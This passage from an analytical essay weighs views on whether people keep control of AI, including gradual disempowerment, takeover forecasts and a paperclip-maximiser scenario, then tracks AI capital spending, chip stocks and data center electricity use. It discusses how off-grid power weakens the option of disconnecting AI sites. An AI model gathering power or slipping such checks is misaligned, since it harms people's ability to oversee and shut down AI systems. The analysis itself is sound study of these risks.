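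Timing is probably the most serious problem for this argument. A writers' strike works because studios need writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence because they are needed, AI would weaken strikes and similar tactics as it took over the work. People would have to push back while they were still needed, possibly before the harm was obvious. If they waited to see how things developed, as Davidson suggests, they could miss that period.

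The process may also be fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described the gradual version, now predicts very rapid progress very soon and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, gradual disempowerment may never happen, and people would have little time to correct anything.

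### AI as an ordinary technology

Others think AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did, so they expect neither a takeover nor a slow loss of control. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy over decades, while remaining a tool that people can and should control.

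Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its use. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, illustrates this with lawyers. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation. The technology diffuses only when many law firms adopt the tool. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the later limits, which come from people's habits, how organizations work and the law. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology although the problems caused by the delay are obvious.

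These limits are also why they think people will stay in charge. They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when somebody puts it to use, and that companies, officials and users can influence how it is used at each step before then. As AI takes over tasks, they expect controlling it to become a growing share of people's jobs. They think this kind of control is possible without solving alignment and doesn't seem particularly hard. They also acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are separate, so AI could spread slowly and still be difficult to control.

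By this argument, the growth in data centers looks like an ordinary investment boom. Companies can buy chips much faster than their customers can reorganize their work, so spending may run ahead of revenue. The podcast Capitalisn't introduced an interview with Narayanan by noting that railroads, electricity and the dot-com era all came with bubbles, and asking whether AI was next. If returns disappoint, boards will cut their budgets and lenders will lend less. Growth would then level off after the rapid doubling described in the first section.

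Software development offers some support for this view. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that many companies and teams now use AI to write nearly all of their code. They still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. This is better evidence about today's systems than about later ones that might also take over the remaining tasks.

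In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, and that the field was nowhere near that point. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added a condition, arguing that the framework is right "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI, which then does the same) breaks with the past. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

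By September he was describing people as a useful bottleneck in AI development, because they can oversee the process as long as it has to pass through them at enough points. He warned that fully automated self-improvement could upset the balance, and he wants regulators to concentrate on it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he now ties human control to people remaining necessary. They differ over whether competing companies will keep people in the process.

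That condition may be tested soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel, a podcaster who until recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Even then, the limits outside the laboratory would not disappear immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect air traffic control, for example, to stay old-fashioned for a while.

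Slow diffusion is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than it seems, because that hypothesis already describes a slow process. A slow pace helps only if people use the time. People can also keep control of how they use a technology long after they have lost any real option of doing without it. Electricity, for example, spread gradually and has no aims of its own, but a country that wanted to give it up today would find that almost impossible.

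### Handing over decisions on purpose

Some would be glad to see AI take over many decisions. Davidson says that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could be better on every count. It might even increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. He compares insisting that humans decide in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He thinks many of the problems of oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

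The comparison with children also shows the risk. A ten-year-old can't dismiss their parents and depends on them continuing to care. A client leaves many decisions to a lawyer too, but can switch lawyers. Handing decisions to AI is much safer if it works like hiring a lawyer, which requires that people can judge the results and take the decisions back.

Mowshowitz doubts that people would remain able to control what they build. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects people to keep giving AI systems more power in a vicious cycle, even if developers succeed in aligning each system to its user. He thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive that for long. Davidson accepts that people should perhaps demand a higher standard of alignment before they hand over decisions. An AI may be aligned without anyone being able to prove it, and he says governments would struggle to trust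 one another's systems if they didn't allow inspections.

A more radical argument is that a gradual, peaceful decline in human power could be good from an impartial point of view, which gives human interests no extra weight. Groups have often lost relative power without being ruined, as England's aristocrats did. If AI systems had lives worth living, or used resources for something valuable, the loss to people might be small compared with the gain.

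That condition is far from certain. In making the strongest case he could for the view he was criticizing, Davidson described a future in which people don't object when an AI sets out to turn resources into paperclips. The AI's goal is worthless by their own standards, but they have adopted beliefs that excuse it. Even if people lose power peacefully, they may not be treated well afterwards. One commenter suggested that whoever held power might prefer a substitute that used fewer resources than living people, such as a simulation that replays humanity's best moments. Davidson answered that supporting everyone now alive would take very few resources, even if each person could have up to eight children. If so, people's treatment would depend less on the resources needed than on whether those in power were willing to provide them, and people who had given up their power could do little to force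 the powerful to do so.

### What each view predicts

The table lists what to expect if each view is right. A world in which a few people hold most of the power fits the left-hand column as long as those people can still overrule their AI systems.

| Point of disagreement | If people keep control | If power passes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income from AI | People own it, or governments tax it and pay it out | AI-run firms reinvest a growing part of it in ways that no person chose |
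| People at the top | Executives and officials overrule AI advice and keep their positions | Those who overrule it lose out to rivals, and overruling becomes rare |
| Public resistance | Strikes, laws and refusals change what companies build | Resistance achieves less as people's work matters less |
| Pace | Use lags behind ability, and spending falls when returns disappoint | AI automates its own development, and people drop out of the process |
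| Delegated decisions | People take decisions back when the results are bad | People want decisions back and can't get them |

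## How fast money and computing power are being committed

Public companies report capital expenditure every quarter, so money is the best documented of the resources going to AI. The usual measure is the combined spending of the four largest spenders: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Fitzgerald's quarterly tally of their results, *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), puts the total at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

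| Period | Capital expenditure of the four largest spenders |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $133 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $172 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $210 billion |
| All of 2026, as expected in October | $720–740 billion |

The annual figures are rounded sums of what the companies reported. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from Fitzgerald's growth rates and running total.

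Amazon and Alphabet account for most of the recent growth.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
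| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The companies' results agree with this tally. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports the same figure for Alphabet from its accounts, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports the same figure for Meta. For Microsoft and Amazon, the figure depends on what one counts. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes leased assets, and 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report, puts its cash spending at $39.4 billion. Amazon's figure is $75.9 billion after excluding leases and subtracting proceeds from sales and incentives, according to 董, in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, an analysis on the financial site Wallstreetcn. These differences total less than $10 billion, compared with an increase of about $96 billion in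 a year.

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 has risen by roughly $90 billion since January, when it totaled about $640 billion. Microsoft, however, has lowered its plan from $190 billion in the spring, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware, to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The latest cut was due to delays by outside suppliers of computing capacity, not weaker demand.

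By the end of September the four had spent over $515 billion, which leaves $205–225 billion of planned spending for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Amazon accounts for most of this apparent pause in growth. 董 calculates that its $220 billion plan leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, 37% less than it spent in the third, whereas Alphabet's plan implies at least $63 billion. Amazon may exceed its plan, or it may have bought equipment in the summer, earlier than usual. Either way, it expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

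The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year. The four companies plan to spend the equivalent of more than 2% of that in 2026, up from about half a percent in 2023. Not all of this spending counts toward US output, because the companies import many of their chips and also build in other countries. Their planned spending also exceeds world investment in oil and gas production in 2025, which the IEA put at just under $570 billion, by over a quarter.

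### How much of the rise is price

Some of the extra money goes to higher prices rather than more computing. AI chips need large amounts of memory to hold the data they are working on, and memory has become much more expensive. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments rose only about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its level a year earlier.

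Analysts disagree on how much of the big cloud companies' spending goes to memory. In April the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 30% for 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, as Tom's Hardware reported. In August TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the 2026 share at 47% and forecast 68% for 2027. TrendForce counts a wider group of companies and includes flash storage, and its estimate followed several more months of price rises.

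Only one of these estimates, from the bank RBC Capital Markets, separates price from volume. *Big Tech capex growth may be far slower than it looks* summarizes the bank's research from early 2026. RBC expected the four companies' spending on data center memory to rise from $107 billion in 2025 to $237 billion in 2026, and attributed $98 billion of the increase to higher prices. By RBC's figures, those higher prices account for about a third of the growth in capital expenditure.

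The true share is probably higher by now. If 30% of the four companies' planned 2026 spending goes to memory, and RBC's figure for 2025 is right, memory accounts for about 35% of the year's growth in spending. If 47% goes to memory, it accounts for nearly three-quarters. Some of that growth comes from buying more memory, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of memory prices. They also combine estimates that cover slightly different companies. Even so, an 84% rise in spending clearly means a much smaller rise in the amount of equipment.

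TrendForce expects total spending to grow 50% in 2027 while memory's share rises from 47% to 68%. Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would then fall by about 9%. The companies could therefore spend a trillion dollars that year and still build slightly less than in 2026.

Higher prices matter less for who gets the resource, because money spent on expensive memory still goes to AI and the memory itself is scarce. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that server memory was absorbing most of the factories' capacity and that buyers had already claimed all of 2026's flash storage output. With total shipments almost flat, more memory for data centers leaves less for phones and personal computers. People can still buy these devices, but they pay more. This is a modest version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear for land and energy, except that companies,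 not AI systems, are outbidding everyone else.

Growth in 2026 may also include purchases that companies would otherwise have made later. Analysts at Dell'Oro Group thought some buyers had done this to avoid price rises, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

### Spending that is not for AI, and AI spending that is not counted

Amazon's $220 billion total overstates its spending on AI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that it covers robots and satellites as well as semiconductors. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion, or about 65%, went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and some of that serves ordinary websites and databases. But Amazon (2026) attributes the growth in its spending, a $94.8 billion increase in net purchases over the past year, mainly to investment in AI.

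The vast majority of Alphabet's spending in the third quarter went to technical infrastructure. About 65% of that bought servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers.

The four companies' total also leaves out a lot of AI spending, including that of specialist cloud companies, Chinese firms and the AI laboratories' own projects. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* covers five companies, which is one reason totals for the same year differ. Some AI hardware never counts as capital expenditure. Alphabet now sells complete systems built on its own AI chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, so other investors bear most of the construction cost. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and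 2029.

### How the companies pay for it

Until recently the four companies could pay for all this from their ordinary business and have plenty left. Their combined free cash flow, which is the cash from their operations minus capital expenditure, was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year before. It was still $150.6 billion over the twelve months to June, so more than half of the year's fall came in a single quarter.

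Amazon's free cash flow has changed the most. Amazon reported $1.2 billion for the twelve months to the end of March, and the twelve-month figure fell to -$7.6 billion in June and -$42.4 billion in September. Alphabet spent 121% of the cash its operations produced in the third quarter, and Meta also spent slightly more than it took in. Microsoft was still generating surplus cash and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders.

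Capital expenditure explains only part of Alphabet's shortfall. In the same quarter, the company also built up stocks of chips for sale, paid a European fine and made large tax payments. Its operating cash flow grew 13% over nine months, but its capital expenditure more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, so a shortfall would have occurred sooner or later.

The companies are filling the funding gap mainly with debt. Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion nine months later, and $48.1 billion of its new borrowing came in the third quarter. Its reported interest bill more than tripled in a year, to $1.7 billion a quarter, but is still small compared with its operating income of $28.1 billion. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, whereas a year earlier it was buying back its shares.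 It has also signed agreements for future purchases and leases worth more than $1 trillion, which don't yet appear as capital expenditure.

Outside investors do not always get a vote in return for their money. Meta plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027 to help pay for investment, acquisitions and staff. Buyers who dislike what Meta builds will be able to sell their shares, but not vote at shareholder meetings.

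### Whether this is a bubble

People who think AI investment is a bubble argue that companies are spending far more than AI can earn. 董 estimates that each additional dollar of AWS revenue comes with nearly four dollars of new spending. Amazon's accounts give a similar ratio. AWS's third-quarter revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, while its capital expenditure was $51.1 billion. This comparison makes the investment look worse than it is, because equipment earns revenue for several years after a company pays for it. But AWS has to keep the new equipment busy for years to recover the money.

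Profits are a poor guide to whether that will happen, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its working life in their accounts. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, less than a sixth of what it spent on new equipment and buildings, so most of that spending has yet to be deducted from its profits.

The companies also depend on one another. Amazon made a profit of $62.6 billion in the second quarter, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mainly from the rising value of its stake in the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had also committed to using 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). If investors lost interest in AI laboratories, Amazon could lose income from a customer and paper gains on an investment at the same time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also lists Meta,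 another of the four largest spenders, among the customers that have just signed new agreements.

Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, rejected the bubble argument in the spring, saying "The bear thesis is garbage." Those who reject it point to revenue. Xinhua reported that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income more than tripled to $11.1 billion. AWS grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that revenue from Azure, its cloud platform, rose 48%. Customers had signed contracts for another $677 billion of Microsoft's services, up 73%.

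The companies also report that they can't meet demand. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as the company installed it. These data centers fill up quickly, whereas the railway and telecom booms left lines and cables that nobody used for years.

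Unmet demand is good evidence that the capacity is useful, but weaker evidence that it will be profitable. Many AI laboratories rent computers with money from investors, so part of today's demand depends on the same investor enthusiasm that finances the supply. Some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling chips, which brings in money only once, unlike renting them out. Microsoft's new commercial orders fell 12% in the third quarter, although the quarter used for comparison included one very large Azure order.

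Customers do seem to want what the companies are building, but Amazon and Alphabet, at least, appear unable to keep building at this rate without outside money. If investors lost confidence, the build-out could therefore slow even while cloud revenue was still growing.

Investors have already shown some impatience. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, erasing about $500 billion of market value, and Amazon's fell about 7% in late trading. Weak growth in search advertising hurt Alphabet, so investors were not reacting only to AI spending. Neither company cut its spending plan. People who expect AI to behave like an ordinary technology predict that boards will cut spending when returns disappoint. October did not properly test this prediction, because the cloud businesses where the returns should appear were doing very well.

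### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from sales and company disclosures, which measures computing power more directly than spending does. It counts the chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022. In January 2026 it put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The total had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months.

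Computing power has grown much faster than spending. The four companies' capital expenditure rose by about 65% a year between 2023 and 2025, while the stock of computing power more than tripled each year. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and the companies have moved more of their budgets to AI.

If the stock kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the following January. The memory shortage makes this doubtful, because processors can't work without memory. Still, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. The chips differ in computing power, so that number can't be added directly to Epoch AI's total.

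Ownership of these chips is harder to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 large AI systems. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in the data in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The United States hosted about 75% of the total and China about 15%.

Those shares are rough and more than a year old. The data covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese systems are especially hard to count because their owners disclose little. The trend toward private ownership is much clearer than the split between countries, and the past year's spending has probably increased the private share. Governments own few of the machines, so a government that wants to influence how they are used will mostly have to rely on laws or contracts.

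The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models partly on computers that belong to Amazon, and Google both rents out and sells its AI chips. One company can own the chip, a second can train the model that runs on it, and a third can decide what the model does. Counts of chips by owner therefore show who could switch the machines off but give little information about who directs the work.

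### Why more spending does not mean equally capable AI

AI capability doesn't rise in step with spending, even though spending is easier to track. This is because algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get the same performance from less computing, or better performance from the same amount.

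Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations (single arithmetic steps), including some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders have typically guessed too high. The number looks huge, but it is small next to the hardware that now exists. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and in training it might achieve 40% of that. With 100,000 of them, the training would take

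$$t = \frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 29 days. The world's entire stock of AI chips, as Epoch AI estimated it in January, could in principle do the same work in under five hours. At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the bill would be about $210 million, or 0.03% of what the four largest spenders plan to spend in 2026.

The final training of a leading model therefore accounts for very little of the build-out. Companies use far more computing power to answer users' requests and run experiments. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them. Spending raises capability, but much of its effect comes later, through discoveries whose size nobody can predict from the amount spent. Kaplan was describing one company's models,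 and other companies may rely more on very large training runs.

Efficiency gains are also lowering the cost of using AI. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year. On Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models for customers, the amount of text processed grew nearly 17-fold in the year to September 2026, while AWS's capital expenditure roughly doubled. Better technology doesn't explain all of that difference, since customers can switch to smaller models and Amazon can move chips from other uses. Still, the gap is far too wide for spending to be a good proxy for use.

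Spending can be a poor measure of AI progress. When spending rises because memory costs more, the increase doesn't make AI more capable. AI might also keep improving after spending fell, if researchers kept finding better methods for the chips they already had. Investors and lenders could therefore reduce funding for AI without slowing its progress nearly as much.

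## How much electricity AI takes

Electricity use is a more physical measure than spending, because a company can spend more on memory and get hardly any more of it. Data centers' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh. Use at AI-focused sites grew 50%, while total electricity use grew 3%.

### How the IEA gets its figures

Nobody meters the world's data centers as a group, so the IEA works from sales of equipment. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes the method, which starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. Shipments and typical lifetimes give the number of servers now running. Each one draws an average power of

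$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + u\,(P_{\text{max}} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

where $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power it draws while doing nothing useful, $P_{\text{max}}$ is the most it draws in practice, and $u$ is its utilization rate. The IEA adds storage and network equipment, then multiplies the total by a ratio that covers cooling and other overhead. In 2025 the computing equipment used 352 TWh and the ratio was 1.38, which gives about 485 TWh.

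The IEA's estimates are weakest in their inputs, because the IEA applies US estimates of server lifetimes and utilization rates to the whole world. Company reports allow a partial check. The data centers of the four largest spenders used about 110 TWh in 2024, up 20% in a year, although the IEA had to infer Amazon's part from its water use. For the United States, the IEA's estimate of 183 TWh in 2024 is close to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 192 TWh. This agreement is only limited support for the IEA's estimate, because the IEA uses a method that the laboratory developed.

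The 17% average combines two very different growth rates. If AI-focused sites used about 155 TWh in 2025 after growing 50%, they added roughly 52 TWh, three-quarters of the whole increase. Conventional data centers grew by only 5% or 6%.

### The outlook for 2030

In November 2026 the IEA's annual World Energy Outlook projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase, according to the news site Asianet Newsable. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the same electricity total, so the IEA expects emissions to grow more slowly than electricity use, which could double. In its spring report the IEA expected renewables to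 supply more than a third of data centers' electricity in 2030, gas about 30% and coal, mainly in China, about 20%.

The November figure is a small upward revision. The spring report had four cases:

| Case | Use in 2030 | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off (faster adoption, shortages ease) | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base (the central projection) | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
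| Headwinds (slower adoption, less investment) | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's highest and lowest cases differ by only 175 TWh in 2030, but by almost 700 TWh in 2035. Until 2030, equipment shortages largely determine how fast electricity use grows, whatever the demand for AI. After that, much more depends on how people use AI, and the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

Even 1,000 TWh for data centers would be only about 3% of the world's electricity use in 2030. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast of 33,600 TWh for total use that year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that total use will rise 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, partly because industry, cooling and electric vehicles will also use more.

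Data centers account for a far larger share of the growth in electricity use in the United States than worldwide. According to the IEA, US data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, or about 5% of the country's electricity. They used 41 TWh more than in 2024, while total US electricity use grew by roughly 2%, or 80 to 90 TWh, so data centers accounted for about half of the growth. The United States also accounted for almost 60% of the worldwide increase in data centers' electricity use. China's data centers added 15 TWh and Europe's only 4 TWh.

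### Where the share is already large

Data centers take 1.7% of the world's electricity, but their share is much larger in the places where they cluster. The IEA finds that they take as much as 20% to 30% of the electricity in some states, cities and regions. In Ireland they took 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office. The Irish regulator now expects new sites to bring their own generation. Virginia has no equivalent official count, but the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated that data centers took about 26% of the state's electricity in 2023. The data center load of Dominion, a utility there, has grown since.

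These places will probably get much of the coming growth, because a new site can use fiber lines built for earlier ones. About 65% of the capacity under construction worldwide is in existing clusters. Nearly all planned capacity in Virginia and Ohio is in existing clusters too, while Texas is mostly getting new clusters around its big cities. If developers built everything they have announced, the share of capacity in clusters would rise from about 60% to more than 70%. Countries with 60% of the world's people have 9% of the capacity.

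Individual projects are also getting bigger. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together draw 50 GW, about the United Kingdom's peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the November outlook. A national average is therefore a poor guide to the demand on a particular grid.

### Why electricity grows more slowly than spending

Growth from 485 TWh to 1,000 TWh in five years is about 16% a year. The four largest spenders' capital expenditure rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a year's spending pays for that year's additions, whereas electricity use depends on everything already running, most of which is still conventional. A company that doubles its spending doubles what it adds, but its total may rise by much less.

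AI data centers are also very expensive for the power they draw. The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge one costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant. The four companies plan to spend roughly $730 billion in 2026. If all of it went to AI data centers at $45,000 per kilowatt, they would get about 16 GW. Running at 70% of capacity, those data centers would use about 100 TWh a year, or a third of one percent of the world's electricity. When memory gets more expensive, the same money buys fewer gigawatts.

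Data centers also use electricity well after companies start paying for them, because they take one or two years to build and operators fill them with servers gradually. Even established sites leave much of their grid-connected capacity unused. In research that the IEA cites, the large cloud companies' sites used 75% of it on average, and smaller shared sites used 57%.

Companies most like to cite efficiency gains, and these are real. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported that its median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, after a 33-fold reduction in 12 months. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion prompts a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centers use. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, calculates that today's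 data center electricity could produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

But a busy chip draws much the same power whatever it is working on, so efficiency mostly lets companies do more with the chips they have, and they have found many uses for that extra capacity. By the IEA's rough estimate, an AI agent that reasons through several steps uses about 50 watt-hours per task, a thousand times as much as a mid-sized model writing a short reply. An agent can also keep working when nobody is waiting for the answer. Efficiency explains well how AI use can grow so much faster than its electricity use, but it explains less of the gap between electricity use and spending.

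Ordinary text prompts need very little of the planned capacity. The rest must be for training, video, agents or business uses that don't show up in public figures. None of the companies that have published their energy use per prompt has published a breakdown by type of use, so utilities and regulators are planning power lines without knowing what the electricity will be for.

Shortages limit growth more directly, and money doesn't remove them quickly. The IEA gives these typical times:

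| What a developer needs | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| The data center itself | 1–2 years |
| A new chip factory, to relieve the memory shortage | about 2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| A grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Memory may be the tightest limit until the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that the world's production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. In the IEA's central projection, companies add about 20 GW a year by 2030, so memory production leaves little room for a faster build-out in the next couple of years. The war in the Gulf has made things worse by cutting exports of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and cannot easily replace.

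Gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025. US buyers ordered about 54 GW, roughly as much as the leading manufacturers worldwide can build in a year. AI was only part of the reason. About 10% of the US orders were to power data centers directly, and another 24 GW went to states with a large or fast-growing data center load. Some buyers were probably ordering early to secure a place in the queue, which makes the wait longer for everyone else.

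### Generating power on site

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by putting a gas plant next to the data center. They have planned over 100 GW of such plants worldwide, most of it in the United States, though Kauf gives a US total of only 47 GW. Much of this capacity may never be built. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 of the plants, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, about three-quarters of that capacity showed no sign of construction, and the completed part was no larger than a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030.

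Reliability makes these plants expensive. A gas turbine is available for 85% to 95% of the year, but data center operators typically want power for at least 99.999% of it, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A 1 GW site therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, or more, so that some can be out of service. It also needs batteries, because AI servers can increase their demand faster than any turbine can respond. One group of AI training servers went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second.

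With the less reliable turbines, electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for power from the grid. An AI company can afford the difference. A kilowatt of data center running at 70% of capacity uses about 6 megawatt-hours a year, so paying $200 instead of $60 adds roughly $860 a year to the cost of running equipment worth $40,000 to $50,000. A developer may accept that extra cost to start earning sooner.

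A site with no grid connection avoids the connection queue, and a grid operator can't cut off its power in a shortage. This weakens one of the simplest checks people have on AI, a utility's ability to disconnect the building. Other checks remain, because the site's own power plant needs permits and usually depends on a gas pipeline that somebody else operates. Building a plant may not be faster than waiting for a grid connection, given the five-year wait for turbines. Most data center operators still prefer a grid connection, and some plan to use their own plant only until they get one. The largest site so far to rely mainly on its own gas power, in Tennessee, began with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and scaled them back when a 150-megawatt grid connection arrived.

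Other electricity customers can be worse off when a data center generates its own power. While turbines are scarce, one that goes to a data center isn't available to a utility. A data center that leaves the grid also stops helping pay for the power lines, and the remaining customers have to cover its share.

### How long until data centers use half of all electricity

The following calculation is arithmetic, not a forecast. Suppose data centers start with a share $s$ of all electricity, their use grows at a rate $g$ each year, and everyone else's grows at a rate $h$. They reach half of the total after

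$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

years. The starting share is 1.7%, and 3.4% a year is close to what the IEA's forecasts imply for all other use. At 16% growth, data centers reach half in about 35 years. At 50% they reach it in about 11.

The 50% growth rate applies only to AI-focused sites, which start from a share of about half a percent. On their own, they would need 14 years. In both cases, the result is very sensitive to the growth rate.

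Growth of 50% a year would soon run into physical limits. In the eleventh year data centers would use about 40,000 TWh of electricity, well above what the world uses today and about 13,500 TWh more than the year before. Supplying that increase would take about 1,500 GW of new power plants running nonstop, while the leading turbine makers can currently build 50 to 60 GW a year.

The 16% rate is physically easier to sustain, but the IEA doesn't expect it to last either. Growth slows to about 5% a year between 2030 and 2035 in its central projection, and to about 10% even in the Lift-Off case. Manufacturers are expanding, and the IEA thinks growth after 2030 could exceed these projections as the shortages ease. Growth could also fall well short of them if AI earned less than investors hope, or if enough communities refused new sites.

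### What has happened to household bills

A new data center can push other people's electricity prices up or down. Most of the cost of a grid is fixed in the short run, because someone has already paid for the plants and lines. If $F$ is the yearly fixed cost, $E$ is the electricity sold and $v$ is the cost of fuel per unit, the average price is roughly

$$p = \frac{F}{E} + v$$

Suppose a utility sells $E$ units of electricity a year and spends $F$ a year on plants and lines, and a new data center raises these by $\Delta E$ and $\Delta F$. If the fuel cost per unit stays the same, the average price falls when $\Delta F / \Delta E$ is less than $F/E$ and rises when it is more. A utility with idle plants can serve the data center at little extra cost, but one whose grid is full has to build more or run its most expensive plants more often.

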